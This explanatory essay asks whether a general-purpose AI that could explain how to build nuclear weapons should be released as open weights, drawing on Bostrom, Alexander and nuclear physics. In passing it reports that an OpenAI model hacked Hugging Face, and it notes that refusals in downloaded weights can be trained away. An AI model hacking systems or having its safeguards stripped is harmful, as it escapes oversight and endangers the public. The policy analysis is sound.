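# Should an AI that could explain how to build a nuclear weapon be kept from public download?

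## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

Developers of artificial intelligence have two main ways to let other people use a system. They can keep it on their own computers and answer requests over the internet, or they can publish it as a file that anyone may copy. In an extreme thought experiment about this choice, a general-purpose AI can answer any question, including how to build a nuclear bomb from materials anyone can buy. Should the public be able to download it and run it in private?

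The imagined AI only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, called such a system an Oracle AI, and much of their concern was that it might have flawed motives of its own. The AI in this thought experiment has no aims and helps whoever holds the copy, so any harm comes from the person asking. It is also "general-purpose", which gives a reason to publish it that a machine able only to design bombs would lack. An AI that could find an unknown route to a bomb could presumably also find unknown routes to medicines and better materials, so withholding it would mean losing some of those benefits.

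The scenario rests on three conditions:

- The ability: the AI can devise a weapon that works and explain it well enough for an ordinary person to build it.
- The ordinary materials: some design exists that needs nothing exotic, and in particular no fissile material, meaning the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear explosion.
- The unrestricted private running: anyone can get a copy and use it on their own hardware, where nobody else can refuse a request, watch the conversation or switch the system off.

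Each condition needs to be examined separately, because any of them could fail while the others held. Whether an AI would have the ability to find a recipe depends on how good AI becomes. Without that ability, a recipe could exist and stay undiscovered for centuries. Whether ordinary materials would be enough depends on physics, and no AI, however intelligent, can find a recipe that physics rules out. If ordinary materials aren't enough, the AI could teach someone very well and that person would still have no uranium. Whether people can run the AI privately depends on what developers choose and what the law allows. If it runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can at least try to stop it from answering.

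*Revolution or Evolution* (Zarka, 2026), a guide for diplomats, notes that real weapons of mass destruction have traditionally required a combination of physical materials and equipment, specialised facilities and human expertise. The mix differs from weapon to weapon. *AI and cheap weapons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes weapons whose cost lies mostly in expertise, among which it counts biological ones, from weapons whose cost lies mostly in physical things. Nuclear weapons are of the second kind, since a builder with free technical advice would still have to pay for uranium enrichment and large-scale manufacturing. The thought experiment gets its force from removing both obstacles, expertise and physical requirements, at once.

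### Weights, safeguards and uplift

A modern AI model is, in effect, a very large mathematical formula. During training, the developer's computers adjust the numbers in that formula, often many billions of them, until the output becomes useful. These numbers, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has them can run the model with suitable hardware and freely available software.

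An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A hosted model stays on its developer's computers, and users send it questions through an app or a paid connection. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes open weights as the only way a model can truly belong to its user, and a hosted model as something a company lends out on its own terms. People often call open-weight models "open source", though strictly that term covers more, such as the code behind a model. The early arguments about "open" AI were mostly about publishing research and code.

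Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also run filters, separate programs that screen questions and answers, and they monitor use so they can close the account of someone who keeps asking about nerve gas. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so a downloaded copy includes them, but a person who has the weights can weaken the refusals by training the model further. The developer's filters and monitoring run on its own machines and are not part of the download.

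Ordinary users are already familiar with the contrast. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that popular chatbots will usually decline to explain how to make explosives from household items, while another type of model, which has recently become easier to get and more popular, never refuses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that "everybody can download and operate their own state-of-the-art model". Of the three conditions, only unrestricted private running is something people already do. The imaginary parts are what the downloaded model knows and what physics would let its owner do with that knowledge.

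Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available to them, so it depends on both the person and the alternatives. Instructions that anyone could copy out of a library book give no uplift, and advice that would greatly improve a beginner's chances may be useless to a weapons physicist. Sceptics therefore ask what an AI adds to a search engine. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks this objection was reasonable for early systems but has weakened since, because models have become good at combining scattered sources into something a person can act on. In the thought experiment, uplift doesn't need to be measured, because the person has no chance of building a bomb without the AI and some chance with it.

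### Where the idea came from

People imagined nuclear weapons within an individual's reach before such weapons existed. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) describes atomic bombs and a world in which everyone knows that a man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city. Wells expected the danger to frighten humanity into forming a single world government. No such government formed after real bombs were built, partly because they required rare materials and the resources of a state.

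This can look like luck. Yudkowsky (2009) makes the point in *Three Worlds Collide*, a science-fiction novella about a human starship that meets two alien species. One of the officers, the Ship's Confessor, asks the commander to imagine laws of physics under which the ancient Greeks could have made the equivalent of nuclear weapons from materials lying around. The commander answers that history "would have been shorter". The Confessor then asks how anyone knows that the real laws make such weapons harder to build. A physicist who noticed an easy way to cause enormous destruction with off-the-shelf hardware would have every reason to hide it. In the story, physicists have hidden one. Human textbooks give one physical constant a value ten orders of magnitude too small, and the true value means that any ship with a medium-sized drive can make a star explode.

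Yudkowsky says in his introduction that he wrote the novella to illustrate points about metaethics (the study of what moral claims are) and rational conduct, so it is not an argument about releasing AI. But it does suggest that the absence of any known recipe for a cheap superweapon is weaker evidence that none exists than it seems, if people who found one would keep quiet. Outside fiction, the strength of this doubt depends on how many people can check. The crew's textbooks could contain a false value for the constant because measuring it took a generator the size of a very small moon. Laboratories in many rival countries have measured the nuclear properties that matter for real weapons, so a cover-up would need all of them. The doubt is stronger for things nobody has looked for yet, and the thought experiment supposes an AI that could look everywhere.

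Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) made the link to AI, days after Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory that would spread its technology as widely as possible. Alexander starts from Wells and invents an alternative history. In 1920, a group of elites who fear that one nation will get the atomic bomb first and rule the world set up their own research project. They become more alarmed when they learn that a bomb needs uranium, which is scarce enough for one country to monopolise. Then their physicists find a different bomb that needs no uranium and can be built from the parts of a Model T engine. Unless the builder gets it exactly right, it usually explodes during assembly and destroys the hemisphere. The elites declare that nobody can monopolise atomic weapons now and post instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres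 are destroyed.

The Model T bomb and the thought experiment both involve ordinary materials and universal distribution, but in the parable the bomb stands for AI itself, and the household instructions stand for published AI research. Alexander feared a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to superhuman ability too fast for anyone to react, and the difficulty of controlling the result. He argued that if research is open, the most careless person in the world sets the pace, since that person can run the latest design before careful people have finished testing it. He worried little about malicious users. Altman had told an interviewer that many AIs in many hands would keep the occasional "Dr. Evil" in check. Alexander replied that if Dr. Evil could control the first superintelligence, everyone should be delighted, because that was more control than anyone had a right to expect. In the thought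 experiment, people do have that control, and there is still a reason to worry.

His conclusion was that AI "probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should". It was a conditional one. He accepted that in a world of slow progress and easily controlled systems, openness would usefully stop any one owner from gathering too much power, and he thought the benefit too small to justify the gamble. The parable cannot settle whether the gamble is a bad one, since it stipulates a bomb that destroys a hemisphere when a hobbyist makes a mistake. It does show that spreading a technology to prevent a monopoly can be worse than the monopoly, and that this needs no villain, only a great many amateurs. (By 2026 Alexander called himself neutral on open-weight models.)

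The essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, emailed Musk a link to it and warned that open-sourcing AI was no cure-all for safety and might increase the risk, according to the exchange reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026). Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, replied that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that as the company came closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He added that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which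 Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange during its legal fight with Musk, as evidence that he had never thought the mission required open-sourcing. The passage quoted in the body of its post leaves out the closing parenthesis, where Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". Other messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* suggest that the founders intended from the beginning to limit openness. In November 2015, before the launch, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted a reply to a *Wired* fact-checker saying that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. None of these messages mentions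 weapon recipes. Sutskever was thinking of a rival with a great deal of hardware, while the thought experiment is about anyone with a computer who wants to do harm.

Later writers went from comparing AI to the bomb to considering an AI that could explain how to build one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already used the term "easy nukes" for imagined nuclear-scale weapons that anyone could make from ordinary materials. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, considered a superintelligent AI purely as a tool. He wrote that there may be simple recipes for mass killing that humanity is at present too stupid to find but such a tool could find. By 2025 he was calling them "recipes for ruin", by which he meant only cheap technologies able to end humanity or kill more than nine people in ten. In his view, easy nuclear weapons would not meet that standard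 alone, though they might set off a wider war that did. He also conceded to sceptics that the danger comes from what is physically possible and is not specific to AI, though a capable AI would help people find such recipes faster. *Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, connected the danger to downloading. It raised the worry that even if one group built a safe and very capable AI, others would release versions without safety constraints, and some users would just want to see what happened.

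### The narrow question and the general one

The narrow question is only about the imagined AI, for which all three conditions are fully met. The general question is which capabilities nobody should distribute, where each condition may be only partly met. A model might save a trained specialist some months but not help a novice. The materials might be hard but not impossible to get. The worst outcome might be ten deaths or ten million. The relevant risk is the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds, which could be close to zero if a model of similar ability is already on the internet.

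Being sure that the imagined AI should be withheld therefore settles very little about any actual model. It does rule out the position that developers should be free to release every model, whatever it can do. The remaining argument is about what a model must be able to do before it should be withheld, and how to tell whether a given model can do it. Someone who dismisses the narrow question because no such bomb is possible still has to answer the general one, since other weapons depend less on rare materials.

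That argument became heated in the summer of 2026. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, attributed the new urgency to two events: the hacking of the model-sharing site Hugging Face by an OpenAI model, and what appeared to be a major step in closing the capability gap. Artzi also complained that self-interest on all sides was keeping the debate shallow. In July more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. Anthropic did not sign, but said it supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". Almost anyone could accept that position, because it doesn't specify which capabilities are dangerous.

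## If such an AI existed, why would letting anyone run it be disastrous?

Suppose that all three conditions hold, so that anyone can privately run an AI that teaches beginners to build a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. Physics may well rule out such a weapon, but the argument against release assumes for the moment that it doesn't. The argument goes like this:

1. Many people would have the model.
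2. A few of them would want to kill on a huge scale.
3. Ordinary materials would leave the authorities nothing to control.
4. Nobody else would see the questions people put to the model.
5. Nobody could recall the weights once people had copied them.
6. So some of those few people would destroy cities.

The conclusion is probable rather than certain, since every would-be bomber might lose heart or make a mistake. But under the premises about materials, privacy and recall, other people would lose their usual chances to intervene, and might not learn of a plot until the bomb exploded. In reality, governments guard uranium and plutonium, and the developer of a hosted model can close suspicious accounts and correct the model for all users at once if it gives dangerous answers.

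Many people would almost certainly use a free AI that could answer any question, but it is less obvious that some of them would want to cause mass destruction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which sets out the easy nukes scenario, Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if it did them great harm. He expects their reasons to include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. Some hackers already disable city services for ransom, though he accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

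Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and can't be deterred. He cites no survey or crime figures for that number, and good ones would be hard to get because no private person has ever had the option of using a nuclear weapon. His argument holds even if nobody wants to end civilisation, because hundreds of people who each hated one city could, acting separately, do as much damage as a vast conspiracy.

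### The arithmetic

A simple formula shows how these small fractions add up:

expected attacks = users × share who would try × chance that an attempt succeeds

If the model has ten million users and one in 100,000 of them would try to build and use a bomb, there will be about 100 attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the expected number of attacks is ten. These figures are invented, so the table below varies them. Its last column assumes that the attempts are independent.

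| Users | Share who would try | Chance of success | Expected attacks | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | practically certain |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | 1 | about 63% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.01 | about 1% |

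Even if 999 of every 1,000 people who try to build a bomb fail, giving ten million people access to the AI still creates about a one in ten chance of losing a city. Limiting access to 10,000 people lowers that chance to about one in 100, before counting any benefit from choosing them carefully.

In this formula, the share who would try has to cover the whole time that the recipe remains usable, which has no obvious end if nobody can recall the file. People who fail may also try again. Users are not a random sample of humanity, because someone who wants a bomb has an unusually good reason to download the model. If anyone can get it, the first two factors multiply to the number of people in the world who would try, regardless of how many harmless people also use the model. At Bostrom's one in a million, that is about 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

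The factors would also change after the first attack. Bostrom expects an attack to make the idea familiar and so attract imitators. Governments would presumably put enormous effort into stopping them, which would lower the chance that later attacks succeed.

In the formula, halving the share of people who would try halves the expected number of attacks. Bostrom calls this share the "apocalyptic residual", and he estimates that halving it would reduce the risk to civilisation from technologies of this kind by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. It might take one, a thousand or 100,000, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. That gap is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude,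 which is 5 to 10 per cent of a range covering three to six orders.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than careful policy.

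Bostrom's first example of a black ball is easy nukes, which he presents as an alternative history. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed by the remark, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of fissile material. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough.

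Bostrom's imaginary Szilard wants to keep this secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the American government banned nuclear physics, some of the students and professors it threw out would work out what the danger was, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. The government could confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would remain scattered around the landscape for years. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute on the spot anyone caught with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can put a bomb together.

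The hypothesis itself is more general. It holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three parts:

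- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are involved.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation.

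Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability and names each after an example:

- Easy nukes (Type-1): a technology makes mass destruction so easy that the apocalyptic residual is very likely to devastate civilisation.
- Safe first strike (Type-2a): powerful actors, usually states, have both the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them, for instance because whoever attacks first survives.
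- Worse global warming (Type-2b): a great many people each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the total is devastating.
- Surprising strangelets (Type-0): a technology carries a hidden risk, so that well-meaning people cause a catastrophe by accident, as if a physics experiment turned the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

Releasing the imagined AI would create a vulnerability of the "easy nukes" kind, but the case against release doesn't depend on the hypothesis. The destruction of ten cities would fall far short of the hypothesis's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people, but it would still be reason enough to withhold a file. Bostrom himself regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

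In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis. His "Friendly World Hypothesis" holds that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. Nielsen had implicitly believed this for most of his life, but taking Bostrom's hypothesis seriously has led him to doubt that open, aggressive exploration of basic science should continue forever.

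### Deterrence and policing

Threats of punishment might deter an extortionist who cares what happens to him afterwards, but they wouldn't deter someone willing to die. Bostrom argues that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if every attacker were certain to be caught. In the formula, deterrence reduces the share of people who would try, but those who remain include the ones willing to die, who worry him most.

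Policing has better prospects, depending on the recipe. Police stop some plots in advance, often because plotters buy something unusual, recruit someone unreliable or talk too much. Bostrom asks how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer could distinguish them from innocent activity. He contrasts a powerful bomb that anyone could make at the kitchen sink in an afternoon with a single bulky device of a few kilotons that takes five semi-skilled people a year. He thinks most cities might escape if the recipe were the harder one. The thought experiment specifies ordinary materials but not how long the work takes, so the chance of stopping a plot could be anywhere between those cases. A slow, conspicuous recipe would make release less catastrophic but hardly acceptable, since even one successful attack could destroy much of a city.

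Bostrom thinks ordinary policing would not be nearly enough for the easiest recipes. He considers four ways of stabilising a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but stopping development altogether would itself be a catastrophe. Changing motives would have to work on nearly everyone, so the remaining options are policing and governance.

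Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", a deliberately Orwellian name. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can demand an explanation or send a police unit. If the system cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world economic output. If a single attack could kill billions, every state would need an equivalent system, because attackers could operate from any state without one. Bostrom predicts that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

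### The objections to surveillance

Critics have mostly attacked this part of the paper. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) see it as an example of where uncritical security thinking may lead, namely "pervasive planetary surveillance" and pre-emptive policing of individuals. They also ask who would define "humanity", and whether emergency measures taken in its name would protect everyone or could serve dominant interests. They worry that a global security elite would run such measures within existing international hierarchies. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a related criticism of the study of existential risk generally. They warn of "response risk", the danger that experts may recommend remedies that do more harm than good, especially when those experts come from a narrow group with unusual values.

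Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that surveillance could produce more of the people it is meant to catch. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. More surveillance could then create more radicals, who would seem to justify still more surveillance. His central case is fictional, and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. But a large enough effect would cancel the benefit of surveillance. If each attempt became ten times less likely to succeed but there were ten times as many attempts, the expected number of successes would stay the same.

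He suggests two alternatives, which are to deradicalise people and to map possible technologies in advance so that researchers can identify the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them. Mapping might help with technologies whose dangers can be recognised early. But for easy nukes, a map detailed enough to show that a household bomb was possible might come close to explaining how to build one.

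Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall. Being able to prevent a catastrophe doesn't give a government a reason to do so, and Tabarrok adds in the comments that such a state could stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics, or might even create them to keep its position. The forum post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* also rejects worldwide surveillance as things stand, because it would make lasting totalitarian rule more likely, though the writer describes the post as quick initial thoughts.

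Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends the panopticon. One objected that Tabarrok had treated an analysis as a proposal. Tabarrok pointed to the paper's opening summary, where Bostrom writes that a general ability to deal with such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Bostrom thinks there would be considerable reason for surveillance if the world were vulnerable, but he declines to judge whether other considerations outweigh it. Futurism reported that at the 2019 TED conference he acknowledged "massive risks" in mass surveillance and global governance.

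These objections all concern how to respond to a black ball, and none is a reason to give out instructions for building the weapon. If anything, the worse the remedy looks, the stronger the case for never needing it. Withholding one model from public download is a very mild measure compared with making everyone wear a camera. It does leave somebody in control of a very powerful AI, and critics who fear concentrated power have reason to ask who.

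### Defenders with the same AI

If everyone has the model, so do the police, engineers and doctors, who greatly outnumber the killers. Tabarrok makes a more precise version of this argument. If every dangerous technology has an antidote, discovering several technologies at once makes it more likely that a danger and its antidote arrive together, and discovering them faster shortens the time between the two. Against a pandemic weapon, the antidote might be cheap vaccines or better protective equipment. Against easily made nuclear weapons, Tabarrok suggests explosion-resistant buildings, or vehicles powered by the same cheap nuclear energy, which would let people live far apart.

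The nuclear examples are not very reassuring, because rebuilding or emptying the world's cities would take decades, while the attacker in the thought experiment needs only instructions and materials from ordinary shops. Bostrom thinks there may be no adequate protective technology against nuclear weapons. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay pointed out that discovering a defence is different from deploying it. Some defences have to work everywhere, all the time, against an attacker who may need to succeed only once, in one place. Tabarrok replied that an antidote should count as one only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both appear at the same time. This definition preserves the theory, but it also means that an AI able to design shelters has not yet supplied an antidote.

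The same commenter asked readers whether they would feel confident that humanity would still be thriving next year if all eight billion people discovered every possible technology tomorrow. Publishing an AI that answers any question would come fairly close to that. Defenders don't need the model to be public. A government or a hospital could use a hosted copy to work on shelters, detectors and medicines, and starting before any release would give it a head start over attackers. A public release might bring in more defenders, but it would also give anyone who wants to build a nuclear weapon access to the model on the same day.

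### One answer is enough

For this one weapon, a page of correct instructions posted online could do about as much harm as the model's weights. The model would still be somewhat more useful to an attacker, since it could help a beginner correct mistakes and find a second method if the authorities blocked the first. But if the method is easy, that help with mistakes hardly matters. Withholding the weights therefore stops working once a single correct answer gets out.

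The instructions could leak through an employee, a spy or a user who gets past a hosted model's safeguards. Someone who means well could also leak them. Bostrom calls the general problem the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each take a step alone, such as publishing a secret, the decision falls to whoever judges the step most favourably, and somebody will probably misjudge it. If 300 people know the instructions and each has a 1 per cent chance of publishing them, the chance that they stay secret is about 5 per cent.

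Perfect secrecy would not prevent rediscovery, so Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best. Nielsen argues that a simple, dangerous recipe could remain undiscovered because chance explores only a tiny part of what is possible, while someone who understands the subject can direct the search. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire is practically unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But a little oxygen and an intense spark would ignite the magnesium, which burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire could spread across the planet. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and starting the fire would then be trivial. Similarly, a second AI as able as the first could find the nuclear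 recipe without any leak.

A developer could help its rivals just by announcing that it was withholding a model, since they would learn that there was something to find. The developer would be in the position of Bostrom's Szilard, unable to explain the danger properly without adding to it. A vague explanation would reveal less, but it would look like an excuse for keeping a valuable product from other people.

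Withholding the model can still gain time. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when someone discovers a dangerous technology and closing if adequate protection becomes affordable. He argues that even a month's delay could matter if the danger builds up month by month. How much time a developer gains depends on how soon another developer builds an equally capable model and whether that developer also withholds it.

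### The fusion generator

John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020) describes how such an AI could lead to disaster even if the person using it doesn't want a bomb. Someone asks GPT-N, an imagined future version of OpenAI's GPT models, to design a cheap and simple fusion generator that could power a house from the garage. The design works, the owner puts the plans online, and soon the world has clean, cheap power. The owner never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, though GPT-N would have answered yes. Eventually other people work out how to do this, and by then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon in a garage.

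Wentworth argues that sharing information is irreversible, so an AI allowed to do only things that people can undo couldn't tell anyone anything. He also argues that a tool is safe only if its user can foresee what might go wrong. Users can usually do that with a table saw, whose dangers are obvious. But a very capable AI is meant for problems too complicated for people to understand fully, so its user may not know which questions to ask. He therefore wants designers to build the safety in, as some manufacturers do with saws that stop when they touch skin. Designers have to get it right only once, but if safety is left to users, they have to get it right every time, and with enough users somebody will fail.

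One commenter objected that nothing is inherently safe and that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technologies. That is a fair reply where people can learn from the first accident, but it is less comforting when the first accident is the publication of plans that nobody can withdraw. Another commenter thought the story was more about the spread of dangerous technology than about AI with the wrong aims, and suggested not releasing the weights of such a model.

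Restricting access would help, since an unrestricted model could give plans for garage bombs to anyone who asked. But a reply in the same discussion called restriction necessary and not sufficient. A small, carefully chosen group could ask for the generator with good intentions, fail to ask about bombs, and publish the design. The number of attackers in the attack formula could then be large even if every user of the AI were harmless, because attackers need only the published plans. A filter for questions about weapons would not flag a question about household electricity.

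A model that volunteered the warning would be safer. The warning could remain in a publicly downloaded copy, because a generator owner who doesn't want to build a bomb has no reason to remove it. That would protect against people who hadn't thought of the danger. But a malicious user could still ask directly how to build a bomb, and one well-meaning user in a thousand might read the warning and decide that cheap power was worth the risk.

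## Could a nuclear weapon be made from ordinary materials at all?

A nuclear weapon almost certainly cannot be made from ordinary materials. Every one built so far has contained fissile material, and after decades of searching, no one has found an alternative that works.

The first obstacle is energy. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, and the best of them release only about twice as much per kilogram as TNT. Matching even a small nuclear weapon, say one equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, would therefore take hundreds of tonnes of explosive. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium releases more energy than 15,000 tonnes of TNT. So the imagined recipe would have to release energy from atomic nuclei rather than from chemical reactions. Physicists know two ways to do that on a large scale: splitting heavy nuclei (fission) and joining light ones (fusion).

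A fission weapon needs a chain reaction, in which a neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, splits a nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. For an explosion, the reaction has to multiply very quickly. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), the two most important materials that can sustain such a reaction are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The numbers identify isotopes, forms of an element that differ only in how many neutrons each atom has. The carbon, silicon and iron in household goods can't be used instead, because splitting their nuclei uses up energy rather than releasing it.

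Almost all soil, rock and water contains a little uranium, but only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for an explosive chain reaction, however large the lump. Uranium-235 is scarce partly because it decays faster than uranium-238, so most of what the young Earth contained is gone. Plutonium-239 decays faster still, losing half its atoms every 24,000 years, and only traces of plutonium exist in nature.

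### Why making it takes a factory

Someone therefore has to make the fissile material. For uranium this means enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 is almost identical chemically and physically to the more common uranium-238, so separating them is difficult and expensive. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium usually contains 90 per cent or more. Plutonium is produced when uranium is used in a nuclear reactor. It is easier in principle to separate from the uranium because it is a different element, but the used fuel is so radioactive that workers need heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the main constraint on building nuclear weapons is the lack of usable fissile material.

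Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. They plan their work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Those 10 tonnes contain about 70 kilograms of uranium-235, mixed with more than 9.9 tonnes of uranium-238.

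Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) explains that these are planning figures that allow for losses in manufacturing, though people often mistake them for the minimum needed for a bomb. The United States Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Adopting the lower figure would be politically difficult because the IAEA is short of money and would have to inspect about twice as often. On either figure, a builder needs kilograms of material that ordinary shops don't sell and ordinary chemistry can't produce.

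The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, shows what it took to produce those kilograms. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes a "massive industrial complex" at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where engineers pursued three enrichment technologies in parallel, and another at Hanford in Washington State for plutonium. According to the accounts reproduced in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the two sites received about 83 per cent of the $21.6 billion spent by the end of 1945, in 1996 prices. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, received about 4 per cent. This division suggests that an AI supplying only the design would save a builder little, although first attempts are expensive and later enrichment methods are far more efficient.

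A thief could avoid the need for factories to produce the nuclear material. In 2024 the world held about 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium, and the plutonium alone amounts to nearly 69,000 significant quantities. For a group without state backing, the obstacle is then the guards and locks around the material. Theft is a serious security problem, but it is outside the thought experiment, in which anyone can buy what they need.

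### Could an AI make the factory smaller?

An AI can't change the properties of uranium, but it might help someone find a cheaper way to enrich it. Enrichment has already become cheaper without AI. The current worry is laser enrichment, which uses finely tuned lasers to separate uranium's isotopes. The best-known version, SILEX, has been in development for decades, and its developers want to use it to make fuel for power stations.

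In 2010, the physicist Francis Slakey and Linda Cohen warned in *Nature*, as quoted by the American Physical Society, that enrichment technologies were becoming "so cheap and so small that they would be virtually undetectable by satellites". Wallace (2016) reported in *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* that Ryan Snyder expected laser enrichment to spread to other countries once it succeeded commercially, as earlier enrichment methods had.

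*The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, cites a 2016 estimate that a laser enrichment plant could be smaller than a basketball court and produce about 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, slightly more than one significant quantity. Commercial centrifuge plants, which use the standard technology, often cover tens of thousands of square metres. A small laser plant could fit inside an ordinary warehouse and would use less electricity, so inspectors would have fewer signs to look for. Hospitals, factories and research laboratories also buy specialised lasers, which makes a suspicious order harder to recognise.

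This is still very far from a recipe anyone could follow. NTI considers a secret laser programme technologically demanding even for a state, and expects many states to have trouble getting the lasers. The think tank CSIS's *SILEX* calls the barriers "prohibitive" for non-state actors (groups without a government's resources), and says the concern is instead technologically capable states that already have nuclear programmes. The commercial history supports that judgement. SILEX's owners had experts, licences and legal uranium, yet completed a large-scale demonstration only in 2025. Their planned plant in Kentucky will cost billions of dollars, though it is meant to fuel power stations and would be much bigger than a secret one.

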